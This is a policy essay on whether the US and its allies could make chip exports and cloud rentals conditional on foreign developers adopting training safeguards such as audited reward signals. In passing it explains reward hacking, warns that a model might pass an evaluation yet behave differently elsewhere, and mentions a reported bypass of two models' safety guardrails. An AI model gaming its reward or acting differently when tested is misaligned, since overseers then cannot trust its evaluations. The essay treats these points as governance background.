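# Export controls and cloud access as leverage over how foreign developers train AI

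## How chip and cloud controls work, and what a training requirement would be

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may receive them and on what terms. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of them. Since October 2022, BIS has applied them to advanced chips, the data-center processors powerful enough to train large AI models. The aim was to limit the computing power, or compute, available to Chinese companies and, through them, the Chinese military. Some people who work on AI safety think the same controls could also be used to influence how developers in other countries train their models.

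Careful supervision of training takes money, staff time and compute. If one country requires it, developers elsewhere can skip it and catch up or pull ahead, and the rule may move the risk abroad instead of reducing it. This is an old worry in regulation, and a government that shares it has a reason never to pass the rule. But the United States and a few allies control most of the supply of advanced chips and much of the cloud industry that rents them out. In principle they could sell chips and cloud access only to foreign developers who accept the same duties as domestic ones.

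*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to control chips rather than the other inputs to training: data, algorithms and skilled people. Thousands of chips in one building draw so much power that they are hard to hide. A seller can keep a chip from a buyer, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Chips and the operations they perform are easy to count. Very few companies control the key steps of chip production. The paper also lists weaknesses, two of which bear directly on leverage. Better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, and controls give buyers a reason to evade them or build their own supply chains.

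### From design to cloud

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that developers train on, and three other American companies, AMD, Google and Amazon, design most of the others used outside China. TSMC fabricates nearly all of these chips in Taiwan, where it also packages each processor with its memory, and it has started to produce some advanced chips in Arizona. Samsung, in South Korea, is a distant second in fabrication.

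TSMC in turn depends on other companies' machines. The scarcest is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which projects the finest circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML sells it. American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA) and Japanese firms (above all Tokyo Electron) make much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects a chip's layers.

High-bandwidth memory is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it working. Most of it comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung, and the third supplier is Micron, in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began controlling certain kinds of this memory in December 2024 through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

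The cloud companies come last. The three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are American, though they run data centers worldwide. A developer that rents from them has "remote access," which, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the chips, software or technology.

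American companies lead in chip design and cloud computing, while companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea handle most of the steps in between. China is building its own version of every step.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The US government can decide whether a Taiwanese factory may sell a chip to a Saudi buyer. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the export regulations, an exporter first has to determine whether an item is "subject to" the regulations, meaning that it falls under US jurisdiction. If it is, the exporter then has to determine whether that item needs a licence for its particular destination and user. Many items under US jurisdiction don't need one.

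An American item stays under US jurisdiction wherever it goes. A foreign product with American parts normally comes under US jurisdiction when controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries such as Iran. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods even if they contain no American content, provided they are made directly with certain American software or technology, or by a plant that depends on it.

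The plant test catches nearly everything. Suppose a Korean start-up designs a processor, TSMC fabricates it in Taiwan and a server maker ships it to Riyadh. The processor may contain no American parts, but US rules apply to it if it is powerful enough to be on the control list, because some of the essential machines in the factory are products of American technology. For advanced chips, the destination clause covers "any location worldwide", and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) confirms that BIS kept this scope when it rewrote the rules in November 2026.

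Chipmaking machines have their own version of the rule. It applies only to shipments to Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. But it covers a broad range of machines, because a single chip inside a machine is enough to bring it under the rule if that chip came from a plant that depends on American technology. BIS exempts exporters in some allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which run their own controls. The United States therefore relies on its allies' cooperation as much as on its own law to control these machines.

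The diffusion rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, went further. It treated a data center full of controlled chips as a plant, and the weights of a sufficiently large model (the numbers that training produces) as that plant's direct product. The model itself could therefore need a US export licence, even if a foreign company had trained it abroad on chips bought years before. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that BIS removed the provision in November 2026. The provision was probably the closest that US export law has come to claiming jurisdiction over the results of training.

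### Licences and the conditions on them

An export licence is government permission to ship a particular item to a particular user for a particular use. The applicant is usually the exporter, such as Nvidia or a server maker, not the laboratory that will train on the chips. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to send chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its parent was headquartered in a restricted country. That month's remote access rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and, with exceptions, the United Arab Emirates to the list.

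How the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews a license application matters as much as whether an exporter has to file one. In October 2023, BIS applied a presumption of approval to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and a presumption of denial to China, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of some chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

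The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to a licence it grants, and the applicant must tell the buyer and the end user which conditions apply to them. A licence based on a false statement is void from the day of issue, and BIS can revoke any licence in whole or in part. Traditional conditions are modest. BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* list a ban on re-export without permission, a ban on military use and a limit to the stated end use and end user. BIS stopped attaching these routinely in December 2014, largely because the regulations already impose them on everyone.

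The January 2026 rule on China requires much more. The buyer must screen its customers so that no prohibited party gets remote access. A qualified third-party laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also submit a list of remote users headquartered in any of eight countries, including China and Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) weighs all this when deciding on the application. These terms show that BIS is willing to make a sale depend on the buyer's conduct. They apply to the chip and its users, though, and don't cover how anyone trains a model.

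CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, points out that neither exporters nor Commerce officials can reliably tell who holds a chip after export, let alone what it is being used for. The controls therefore treat harmless and dangerous buyers in the same country alike. In October 2023 BIS looked for a way around this by inviting proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models with worrying capabilities, and suggested that it might exempt such chips from control. CNAS wants to build on that with "conditional export licensing", under which chips with approved security features would be exempt from new restrictions. The condition applies to the chip's design, so a buyer would meet it just by buying an approved chip.

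A cloud company rents out computing capacity, so it can cut off a customer the same day it learns of a breach, whereas a chip manufacturer can only withhold the next shipment. But for years BIS advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because nothing crossed a border to the user. The remote access rule of November 2026 works around that position by controlling the chips inside the data center.

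### Three kinds of training requirement

A training requirement is a rule about how a developer makes a model, rather than who may own the hardware or what the finished product may do in the market. Training requirements differ in what an inspector would have to examine.

The simplest controls limit inputs. A government could forbid training runs above a set number of operations, or allow a buyer only chips that cannot work together in large groups. The hardware can partly enforce such limits. CNAS describes chips whose fast connections reach only a limited number of neighbors, which would cap the size of the cluster. Sastry and colleagues discuss the same mechanism, which they call compute caps. Such a cap slows a developer down but doesn't require it to supervise anything.

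A requirement on process governs what happens during training. It can require tests at fixed intervals, logs that the developer must keep, or a particular method of supervision, such as scalable oversight. Developers shape much of a model's behavior by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or another program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is called the reward signal. When the work is too long or too specialized for the scorer to judge, the model can score well with answers that only look right, and training then makes such answers more likely. Scalable oversight methods are meant to keep scores accurate in these cases. In one method, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In another, a second model looks for flaws in the first model's work and shows them to a reviewer. All of these methods use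 extra compute or expert time, which a competitor abroad would want to avoid.

Finally, a government can regulate results by requiring the finished model to pass an evaluation, such as a test of whether it will help someone make a biological weapon. An inspector then needs access to the model but not to the training run. The developer can pass in the cheapest way it finds, which is efficient if the test is good. The danger is that a model might pass the test and still behave differently elsewhere.

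Of the three, only a process requirement directly equalizes the cost of supervision. It is also the hardest to police from outside, because the evidence that someone audited a reward signal sits in the developer's own software and records, whereas chips are physical objects that can be counted.

### Refusing to sell, and selling on terms

Denial and conditional access use the same licences and the same list of chips, but only conditional access requires the buyer's cooperation, because the buyer has to agree to the conditions and then keep to them. Under denial, the seller only has to keep the chips from reaching the buyer, but it gives up any say over how the buyer uses whatever else it can get.

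A foreign developer's decision to accept a seller's terms is separate from its decision to keep them. Let V be what the chips are worth to the developer, c the cost of meeting the terms, and U the value of its best alternative, such as a domestic chip, a smuggled one or a cluster it can rent without scrutiny. The developer accepts only if V − c > U. Once it has the chips, a purely self-interested developer keeps the terms only if c < p × L, where p is the chance that the seller detects a breach and L is the value of the future supply the developer would then lose. If nobody can check a condition, p is near zero, and such a developer will break even a condition that costs little to meet. The seller must also be willing to give up future sales, or the threat of losing L is empty.

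Washington can set conditions for a foreign government or for a single company. If it asks a government to pass a training law in return for easier access, that government's own inspectors enforce the law, which binds every developer in the country, including any that buy no American chips. But this approach takes years, and a government can pass a law and then neglect to enforce it. A condition on one company can go into a licence immediately, but it binds only that company, and only for as long as the company wants more chips.

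Within a few months, US policy toward the Emirates applied controls both to the whole country and to individual entities, though for security and trade reasons and not to influence training. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the United States moved the whole country into A:5, its group of most trusted export partners. Holland & Knight note that by November exporters again needed a licence to send advanced chips there, unless the transaction involved only preapproved entities.

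### Labs A and B

Two hypothetical developers, Lab A, headquartered in the Gulf, and Lab B, headquartered in China, each want 20,000 advanced chips. The same condition applies to both. Whenever either lab trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, an auditor must check the reward signals using a prescribed oversight method, and the lab must keep the records.

A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, could reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in roughly 145 days. Each H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. The cluster would then perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^26 in 12.5 million seconds. Newer chips would need less than half the time. If the audit used a tenth as much compute as the training run (an assumed figure, since the actual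 amount depends heavily on the method), it would occupy the H100 cluster for another two weeks.

The wording leaves gaps. A run of 9 × 10^25 operations falls below the threshold and would not be audited. Most of the compute in a large run has traditionally gone into the first stage, when the model learns to predict text and there is no reward signal of this kind to examine. A lab could therefore download another developer's pre-trained model, add only the reinforcement learning, and claim to be far below the threshold, unless the condition also counts that developer's operations.

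The two labs face very different licensing rules. If Lab A is in the Emirates and it and everyone else in the transaction are on the preapproved list, the exporter needs no licence, and BIS would have to write the training condition into the terms of preapproval. If Lab A is in Saudi Arabia, the exporter needs a licence, which could include the condition. Either way, Lab A has a fair chance of getting chips without promising anything about training, so the condition would be an added burden. The exporter to Lab B needs a licence even if the chips are going to a data center in Norway, because the rule depends on where the company is headquartered. Case-by-case review is available to that exporter only for certain chips. For the rest, Lab B would be accepting the condition in exchange for chips it cannot otherwise lawfully buy.

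The controls also apply when Lab B rents its chips. US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply any data center that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Lab B's 20,000 H100s would total about 320 million TPP, or about 27 times the threshold.

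## The case for tying access to safety rules

Supporters of conditional access want the United States and its allies to keep selling advanced chips abroad in return for safety rules, but they disagree about who should have to meet those rules. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club of states that regulate their own developers and share the benefits of AI among themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar large chip exports to any state that an international agency has not found compliant with its safeguards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying whole jurisdictions and restricting trade with those that are not certified. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga, 2025) proposes rewarding American chip companies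 for building security features into the chips they sell, without requiring anything of foreign governments.

| Proposal | Who carries the duty | Who judges compliance | What a violator loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Member states | A new intergovernmental body, fellow members, and powerful states through their own intelligence and diplomacy | Membership, and with it advanced AI hardware and software |
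| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | States that want to import advanced chips in bulk | A new International AI Agency | Large chip shipments, until it complies again |
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | Jurisdictions, through their own regulators | A new International AI Organization | Foreign markets for goods that contain its AI, and possibly chip imports |
| Conditional export controls (Burga) | Chip companies | BIS, with other US agencies | Licence-free sales above a low yearly cap per buyer |

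### What the proposals would require

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, named his plan after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. Members of Chips for Peace would commit to regulating frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undercutting either effort. The benefits would partly compensate members for the burden of the rules. They could include subsidized access to models, dedicated computing capacity or cash, and would go especially to members in the Global South, which would help decide what they received. Members would carry out the third commitment by coordinating export controls on chips, and perhaps on cloud capacity and the weights of high-risk models.

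O'Keefe himself warns that a state could join, collect the shared chips and model weights, and then leave with them. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a Harvard JOLT Digest commentary that supports the plan, also asks what the United States would gain from sharing its most advanced technology. Part of its answer is that China might otherwise make a similar offer and build its own bloc.

O'Keefe leaves the content of the safety standards mostly open because nobody yet knows how to solve all the problems they would address, including the one scalable oversight is meant to fix. He suggests starting with a test for dangerous capabilities before release, and any model without such capabilities would be exempt from the scheme. At least at first, then, Chips for Peace would regulate the results of training but not the training process.

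Belfield comes closer to a training requirement. His domestic rules start at 10^26 operations, the threshold in the example of Labs A and B. A company planning a run above that threshold would have to notify its government before training and, in time, submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as the builder of a nuclear plant must. Evaluators would test the model during and after training. Regulators might eventually have to approve each run in advance. These rules don't prescribe how to supervise a model, but a government that already reviews training plans could add a supervision rule without building a new system.

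The International AI Agency would turn such national rules into common safeguards and check that states comply with them. It would begin by comparing published documents, then try remote cryptographic checks, and much later perhaps send inspectors into data centers. Belfield would also phase in the chip agreement slowly. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and log its transfers in a registry. He thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough for this registry. Audits and security hardware would follow, and members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last stage. He expects the whole structure to take years or decades.

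Belfield argues that a chip-producing country would agree to tie access to safety rules because, once it regulates its own developers, it will not want to supply a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, that undercuts them. This is the same worry about competition that first led people to conditional access.

Trager and colleagues take aviation, shipping and money laundering as their models. In each field, an international body sets standards for national regulators, who deal with the companies. A similar system for AI would spare the leading countries from admitting foreign inspectors to their laboratories. Members would also ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. This would give them a second kind of leverage, because even a country that made all its own chips would lose customers. The ban would be hard to apply, though, since a customs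 officer cannot tell which model helped to design a car.

Members could also make enforcement a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Governments normally have to act together to enforce a rule, but under this system they would have to act together to stop enforcing it. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack think a few major players could start the system and draw in the others. However, the system would exclude military and intelligence AI, so a government would have an obvious way to avoid certifying a project, by making it a military or intelligence one.

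A certifier would also need a standard to certify against. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all the jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ on almost everything else. Seventeen of the twenty define which general-purpose AI their rules cover, but only the European Union and South Korea define it by a property of the model itself, using a numerical threshold. A condition applying above 10^26 operations would therefore have no close counterpart in most of these jurisdictions.

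Burga's proposal is much smaller and would have been much quicker to adopt. He wanted BIS to lower the number of advanced chips that a company in certain less trusted countries could import each year without a licence, from the equivalent of 1,700 H100s to 200. These countries included India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. Chips that earned a "High Security" certificate would keep the higher limit. To qualify, a chip would have to resist tampering and either let BIS confirm its location or throttle itself when misused.

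The buyer's only duty would be to choose a certified chip. Burga, a co-author of the CNAS working paper on conditional licensing, cites a 2016 rule in which BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a set standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard. This is decent evidence that companies will redesign a product to escape a control, at least when the redesign is cheap, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a foreign laboratory would change how it trains AI.

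The quantities are also too small to affect the largest developers. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed for Labs A and B, 1,700 H100s would need more than four and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. Burga also drafted the proposal as an amendment to the diffusion rule of January 2025, which is no longer in force. Still, the idea of trading looser controls for safer hardware doesn't depend on those numbers.

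The proposals disagree most about China. Burga excludes both China and Russia, arguing that a determined state could defeat the security features. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely to come first, but he points out that his agreement would at least give China a way to earn chips that existing controls deny it. O'Keefe leaves membership open and concedes that his plan would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and remained outside the plan. The Harvard JOLT Digest commentary goes further and would invite countries because they might become technologically independent, even if they are not like-minded. On this view, the best time to offer China terms is before it becomes technologically independent, although Washington has the least reason to offer them then.

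### What nuclear suppliers asked for and got

Governments have attached conditions to nuclear exports for decades, and both O'Keefe and Belfield draw on that experience. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article III makes safeguards a condition of supply, and Belfield models his agreement on it. He describes the article as restricting what can be exported to states that have not been found compliant.

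The treaty's supply condition is narrower than that. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a US Congressional Research Service primer, explain that the safeguards it requires for exports apply to the exported items and to nuclear material made with them. American law also requires a buyer without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. A chip condition could likewise cover only the models a developer trains on American chips, or every model the developer trains.

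Before an American company can export a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel, the US government must have an agreement with the buyer's government under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The Act lists nine criteria for these "123 agreements" with states that lack nuclear weapons. Among other things, the buyer must permanently keep safeguards on what it receives, protect it physically and never put it to military use. It must also get American consent before transferring, enriching or reprocessing the material. Enrichment concentrates the useful part of uranium, reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and both can produce material for a bomb. Each export then needs its own licence.

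The penalties are severe on paper. If the buyer sets off a nuclear explosive or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the return of everything it supplied, along with any weapons-usable material produced with it. The law also requires exports to stop after a material breach, but the president can waive this requirement if stopping them would seriously damage non-proliferation goals or endanger national security.

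The United States has concluded more than twenty of these agreements, and none of those in force needed a presidential exemption from the nine criteria. But in 2006 Congress exempted cooperation with India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, from some of the Act's requirements. Congress was slower to allow exports to China. It approved an agreement in 1985 but blocked export licences until the president certified that China would use the items peacefully, which no president did until January 1998.

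American negotiators have had less success with terms that go beyond the Act. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich or reprocess at all. It also agreed to bring into force the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared sites. A State Department spokesman called the agreement "the gold standard". By December 2013 the Obama administration had decided not to demand the same of every country. Vietnam's 2014 agreement contained only a statement in its preamble that Vietnam intended to buy its fuel on international markets.

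Saudi Arabia got much better terms than the Emirates. According to Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), the kingdom had long said it could turn to China or Russia, which have different non-proliferation standards. The agreement it signed with the United States in July 2026 allows enrichment and reprocessing and omits the Additional Protocol, which the Biden administration's version had included. According to a government memo described in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), the agreement lacks the gold-standard terms but does not oblige Washington to transfer enrichment technology. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI expected the agreement to take effect in December.

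The rival suppliers and the prospect of reactor sales worth tens of billions of dollars probably both strengthened the Saudi position, though it is hard to say which mattered more. Conceding terms to one buyer makes it harder to get them from the next. Matthew Bunn, a proliferation expert at Harvard, told NPR that Iran was now less likely to accept intrusive inspections, because Saudi Arabia had not accepted them. In the Associated Press article *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026), Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies called it revolutionary that the United States had not asked for the strongest safeguards available.

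According to the memo, even the Saudi agreement includes non-proliferation terms under the Atomic Energy Act. Terms that Congress wrote into law have lasted better than terms that each administration had to negotiate. This suggests that a training requirement in a chip licence might not last, because BIS can set and drop licence conditions at its own discretion.

Chip suppliers have one advantage over nuclear suppliers because there are fewer of them. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the main international list of nuclear-related exports, while many steps in making an advanced chip have only one to three companies. The analogy fails on how the goods are used. O'Keefe stresses that advanced chips have far more harmless and beneficial uses than highly enriched uranium. Access is therefore more valuable to the buyer, but cutting a buyer off also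 does more damage to work that nobody wanted to stop.

### When a developer would accept terms, and when it would keep them

The case for conditional access rests on five premises: buyers cannot easily replace what the seller provides, they would rather comply than lose access, someone will notice if they break the terms, they believe the seller would then cut them off, and the seller cares enough about safety to demand it.

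All but the last of these fit into the earlier test for accepting and keeping a seller's terms. The test consists of two inequalities, where C is the cost of complying, G is the developer's gain over its best alternative (V − U), and p and L have the same meanings as before.

The developer accepts the terms if C ≤ G.

It complies honestly if C ≤ p × L.

Suppose G and L are both $1 billion for Lab A, and the required audits would cost $150 million. Lab A accepts the terms because it comes out $850 million ahead. But if the seller has only a 10 percent chance of catching Lab A skipping the audits, skipping them saves $150 million at an expected cost of $100 million, so Lab A signs and then cheats. Lab A complies if the chance of being caught is above the break-even point of 15 percent. At 20 percent, for example, the expected cost of cheating is $200 million.

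The dollar figures are invented, but they show why a seller can learn very little about whether a condition works by counting the buyers who accept it. The model leaves out some reasons to behave well, such as legal penalties, reputation, and engineers who would object or talk to a journalist. It also treats compliance as all or nothing, when a real developer could run the audits badly.

Each proposal tries to shift these quantities. O'Keefe's shared benefits raise G, and they also raise L if other members can withdraw them. The import bans of Trager and colleagues do the same, because an uncertified developer would lose customers as well as chips. Burga's proposal would bring the buyer's cost close to zero by putting the safeguard in the hardware. Belfield argues that C would be a small fraction of what developers already spend, since only a few companies do the largest training runs, and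 only once or twice a year. That is plausible for notices and risk assessments, but less obvious for a supervision method that uses extra compute throughout training.

G and L both depend on how much compute a developer needs and how easily it can get that compute elsewhere, including from China's own chips. Belfield says his case would weaken if better algorithms reduced the compute needed or if developers learned to train across many scattered sites.

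The value of p is the least certain because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, the controls themselves provide no way to check how buyers use chips after the sale. O'Keefe admits that he does not know whether monitoring can work at an acceptable cost. In the example, a seller with a 10 percent chance of detection would have to raise L to $1.5 billion to get the same result as with a 15 percent chance and an L of $1 billion.

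### Rented compute and delivered chips

In the example, G and L were equal, but they often differ because a developer weighs G when it signs and L later, when it decides whether to cheat. By then it may already have most of what it wanted.

Suppose Lab A buys its 20,000 chips outright, and $800 million of the $1 billion comes from using chips already in its building, which the seller cannot take back. The seller can only withhold later shipments, repairs and software support, worth the remaining $200 million. Lab A now complies only if the chance of detection is at least 75 percent. If the later supply were worth just $100 million, Lab A would cheat even if detection were certain, because it would save more by cheating than it would lose from the penalty.

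If Lab A rents the same chips, it starts the lease with almost the whole $1 billion still ahead of it. The provider can cut it off in the middle of a training run, so a 15 percent chance of detection is again enough. This is the main reason cloud access gives a seller more leverage than chip sales. The advantage shrinks as the lease runs down, and it drops sharply once the lab has finished training and copied the weights to its own machines. If auditors discover a breach a month later, the lab loses only its next model. The lab also loses less if another provider will take it on, so the providers would have to act together.

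Belfield argues that stockpiling delivered chips is of little use, because new generations arrive so fast that a developer that loses access to them soon falls behind. This keeps L high for a company competing at the frontier. L is much lower for a laboratory content to stay a generation behind, although such a laboratory might still train a model large enough to worry about.

Belfield and Burga also describe hardware that would make owned chips more like rented ones. Each chip would need a renewable digital permit and would slow down or stop working without it. The seller could then cut off chips it had already delivered, and L would include their remaining value. This depends on the permit system withstanding years of possible tampering by owners who have strong reasons to break it. It would also make foreign buyers more nervous about American chips, whatever the conditions were.

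### Whether the seller would follow through

A penalty deters a developer only if the developer expects it to be enforced. If Lab A thinks there is an even chance that the US government will overlook a proven breach, its expected loss with a 20 percent chance of detection falls from $200 million to $100 million, and it goes back to cheating. Lab A has some reason to expect leniency, because cutting off a large customer costs American companies money, and in the nuclear case Congress gave the president power to waive even a mandatory cutoff.

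The US government clearly has the legal power to withhold access. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that the statute and regulations behind the diffusion rule remained in force after the rule was withdrawn. It also describes a US letter that required a licence to provide Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, reportedly after someone found a way around their safety guardrails. The government is therefore willing to restrict a valuable American product for a safety-related reason. But because that restriction applied to all foreigners, however careful they were, it gave them no reason to change their behaviour.

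For the threat to work, a developer must also believe that complying will preserve its access. L is the difference between what an honest developer gets and what a cheat gets. If the United States might cut off both for reasons unrelated to training, L shrinks, and developers have less reason to be honest. After the United States changed the Emirates' status twice within a few months, a laboratory there could reasonably wonder whether complying would protect its access.

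Neither inequality contains the last premise. With the same G and L, a government could ask for investment at home, a share of the revenue or looser ties with China, all of which are easier to check than the quality of an audit. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using chip controls to stop the largest training runs, but say they do not assume the political will exists. O'Keefe's plan works best if private companies do most of the development and member states regulate them in good faith. He worries that governments will go easy on their national champions and find it even harder to regulate systems they are building themselves.

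## The cases for refusing, for selling freely and for negotiating instead

The US public debate over chip exports is mostly about whether to sell to China at all, and rarely about how buyers train their models. But the main camps all give reasons that would also count against making access conditional on how buyers train. Some would refuse to sell a rival advanced chips whatever it promised. Nvidia and several officials in the Trump administration would sell widely and rely on buyers' dependence for influence. Others doubt that one side can impose safety rules on the other and would rather negotiate rules that bind both.

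### Refusing a rival on any terms

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, is probably the best-known advocate of refusal. In January 2026, when the United States was moving to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not Nvidia's best, he said this was a bit like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap with the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that the American lead "has to be sustained", and that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to it.

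Chips are general-purpose, so a laboratory that honestly audits every reward signal in one training run can use the same cluster the next month to build a tool for cyberattacks. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) points out that American companies cannot control what customers do with chips after selling them, and that buyers can resell them or rent them out. Those who would refuse sales therefore reject the assumption that someone will notice when a buyer breaks its terms.

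They also disagree about the seller's choice, whereas the two inequalities for Lab A and Lab B describe only the buyer's. Let q be the chance that Lab B keeps the terms, S the value to the United States of having Lab B train more safely, and H the harm from giving a rival 20,000 more advanced chips. Selling on terms is better than refusing only if q × S > H. If H is greater than S, the sale is a mistake even if better inspection raises q to 1.

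Refusal can also be defended on safety grounds. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei was asked how someone who worried about an AI race could support export controls. He replied that if the two countries were evenly matched at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead, but a country with a comfortable lead could slow down. Refusal would keep competitors so far behind that the burden of careful supervision no longer mattered to the leader, whereas conditional access would place the same burden on competitors.

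In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. He still wanted democracies to hold a lead "as large as possible", as quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. But a lead only allows a slowdown as long as the lead itself. If the United States led by one year and wanted to slow down for two, it would need China to slow down as well. Amodei's plan ends with an attempt at global coordination, and at that point a government that refuses to sell also needs something to offer.

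Supporters of conditional access can concede the argument over Lab B, as Burga does when he leaves China out of his scheme, and still set terms for Lab A. Those who favor refusing sales themselves suggest ways to check buyers like Lab A. AI Frontiers would rent chips instead of selling them, so cloud companies could vet customers and stop prohibited training runs. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each American developer, with employee-like access, and confirm that it follows the training practices it claims to follow. A lease for Lab A could require the same evaluators. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes mandatory third-party testing of large models at home, with a government power to block their release. A country that adopted those rules would at least have a standard it could ask its customers to meet.

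This reply is much weaker in China's case. A Chinese laboratory seems unlikely to admit evaluators whom Washington trusts, so H would be as large as before. But by refusing, Washington also gives up any say over how the laboratory trains on other chips.

### Ball's objection to controls built into chips

Belfield and Burga hoped that hardware could make a delivered chip more like a rented one. Dean Ball, who later became the main staff author of President Trump's executive order on AI exports, thinks such hardware would itself be dangerous. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) considers chips with an extra processor that tracks their location and security status and might also examine the computations running on them. Ball argues that a mechanism for examining computations would at least be a "government-mandated security vulnerability"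 in every frontier AI chip, and that at worst the government could use it to watch all the AI computing done on those chips.

Ball cites as a precedent the American law that requires telephone companies to give the police a way to tap calls. He notes that this access was at least part of what let Chinese hackers into American telecommunications systems. He also expects that people would move their work to hardware without the mechanism, since they can already run sophisticated models on consumer machines.

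Ball was writing about rules for American users. The objection seems stronger abroad, where Lab A would have to accept a weakness that a foreign government had designed. Ball says export controls have worked reasonably well against China, but he thinks any further mechanism would give rivals more reason to build their own computing industry, which he regards as inevitable in the end.

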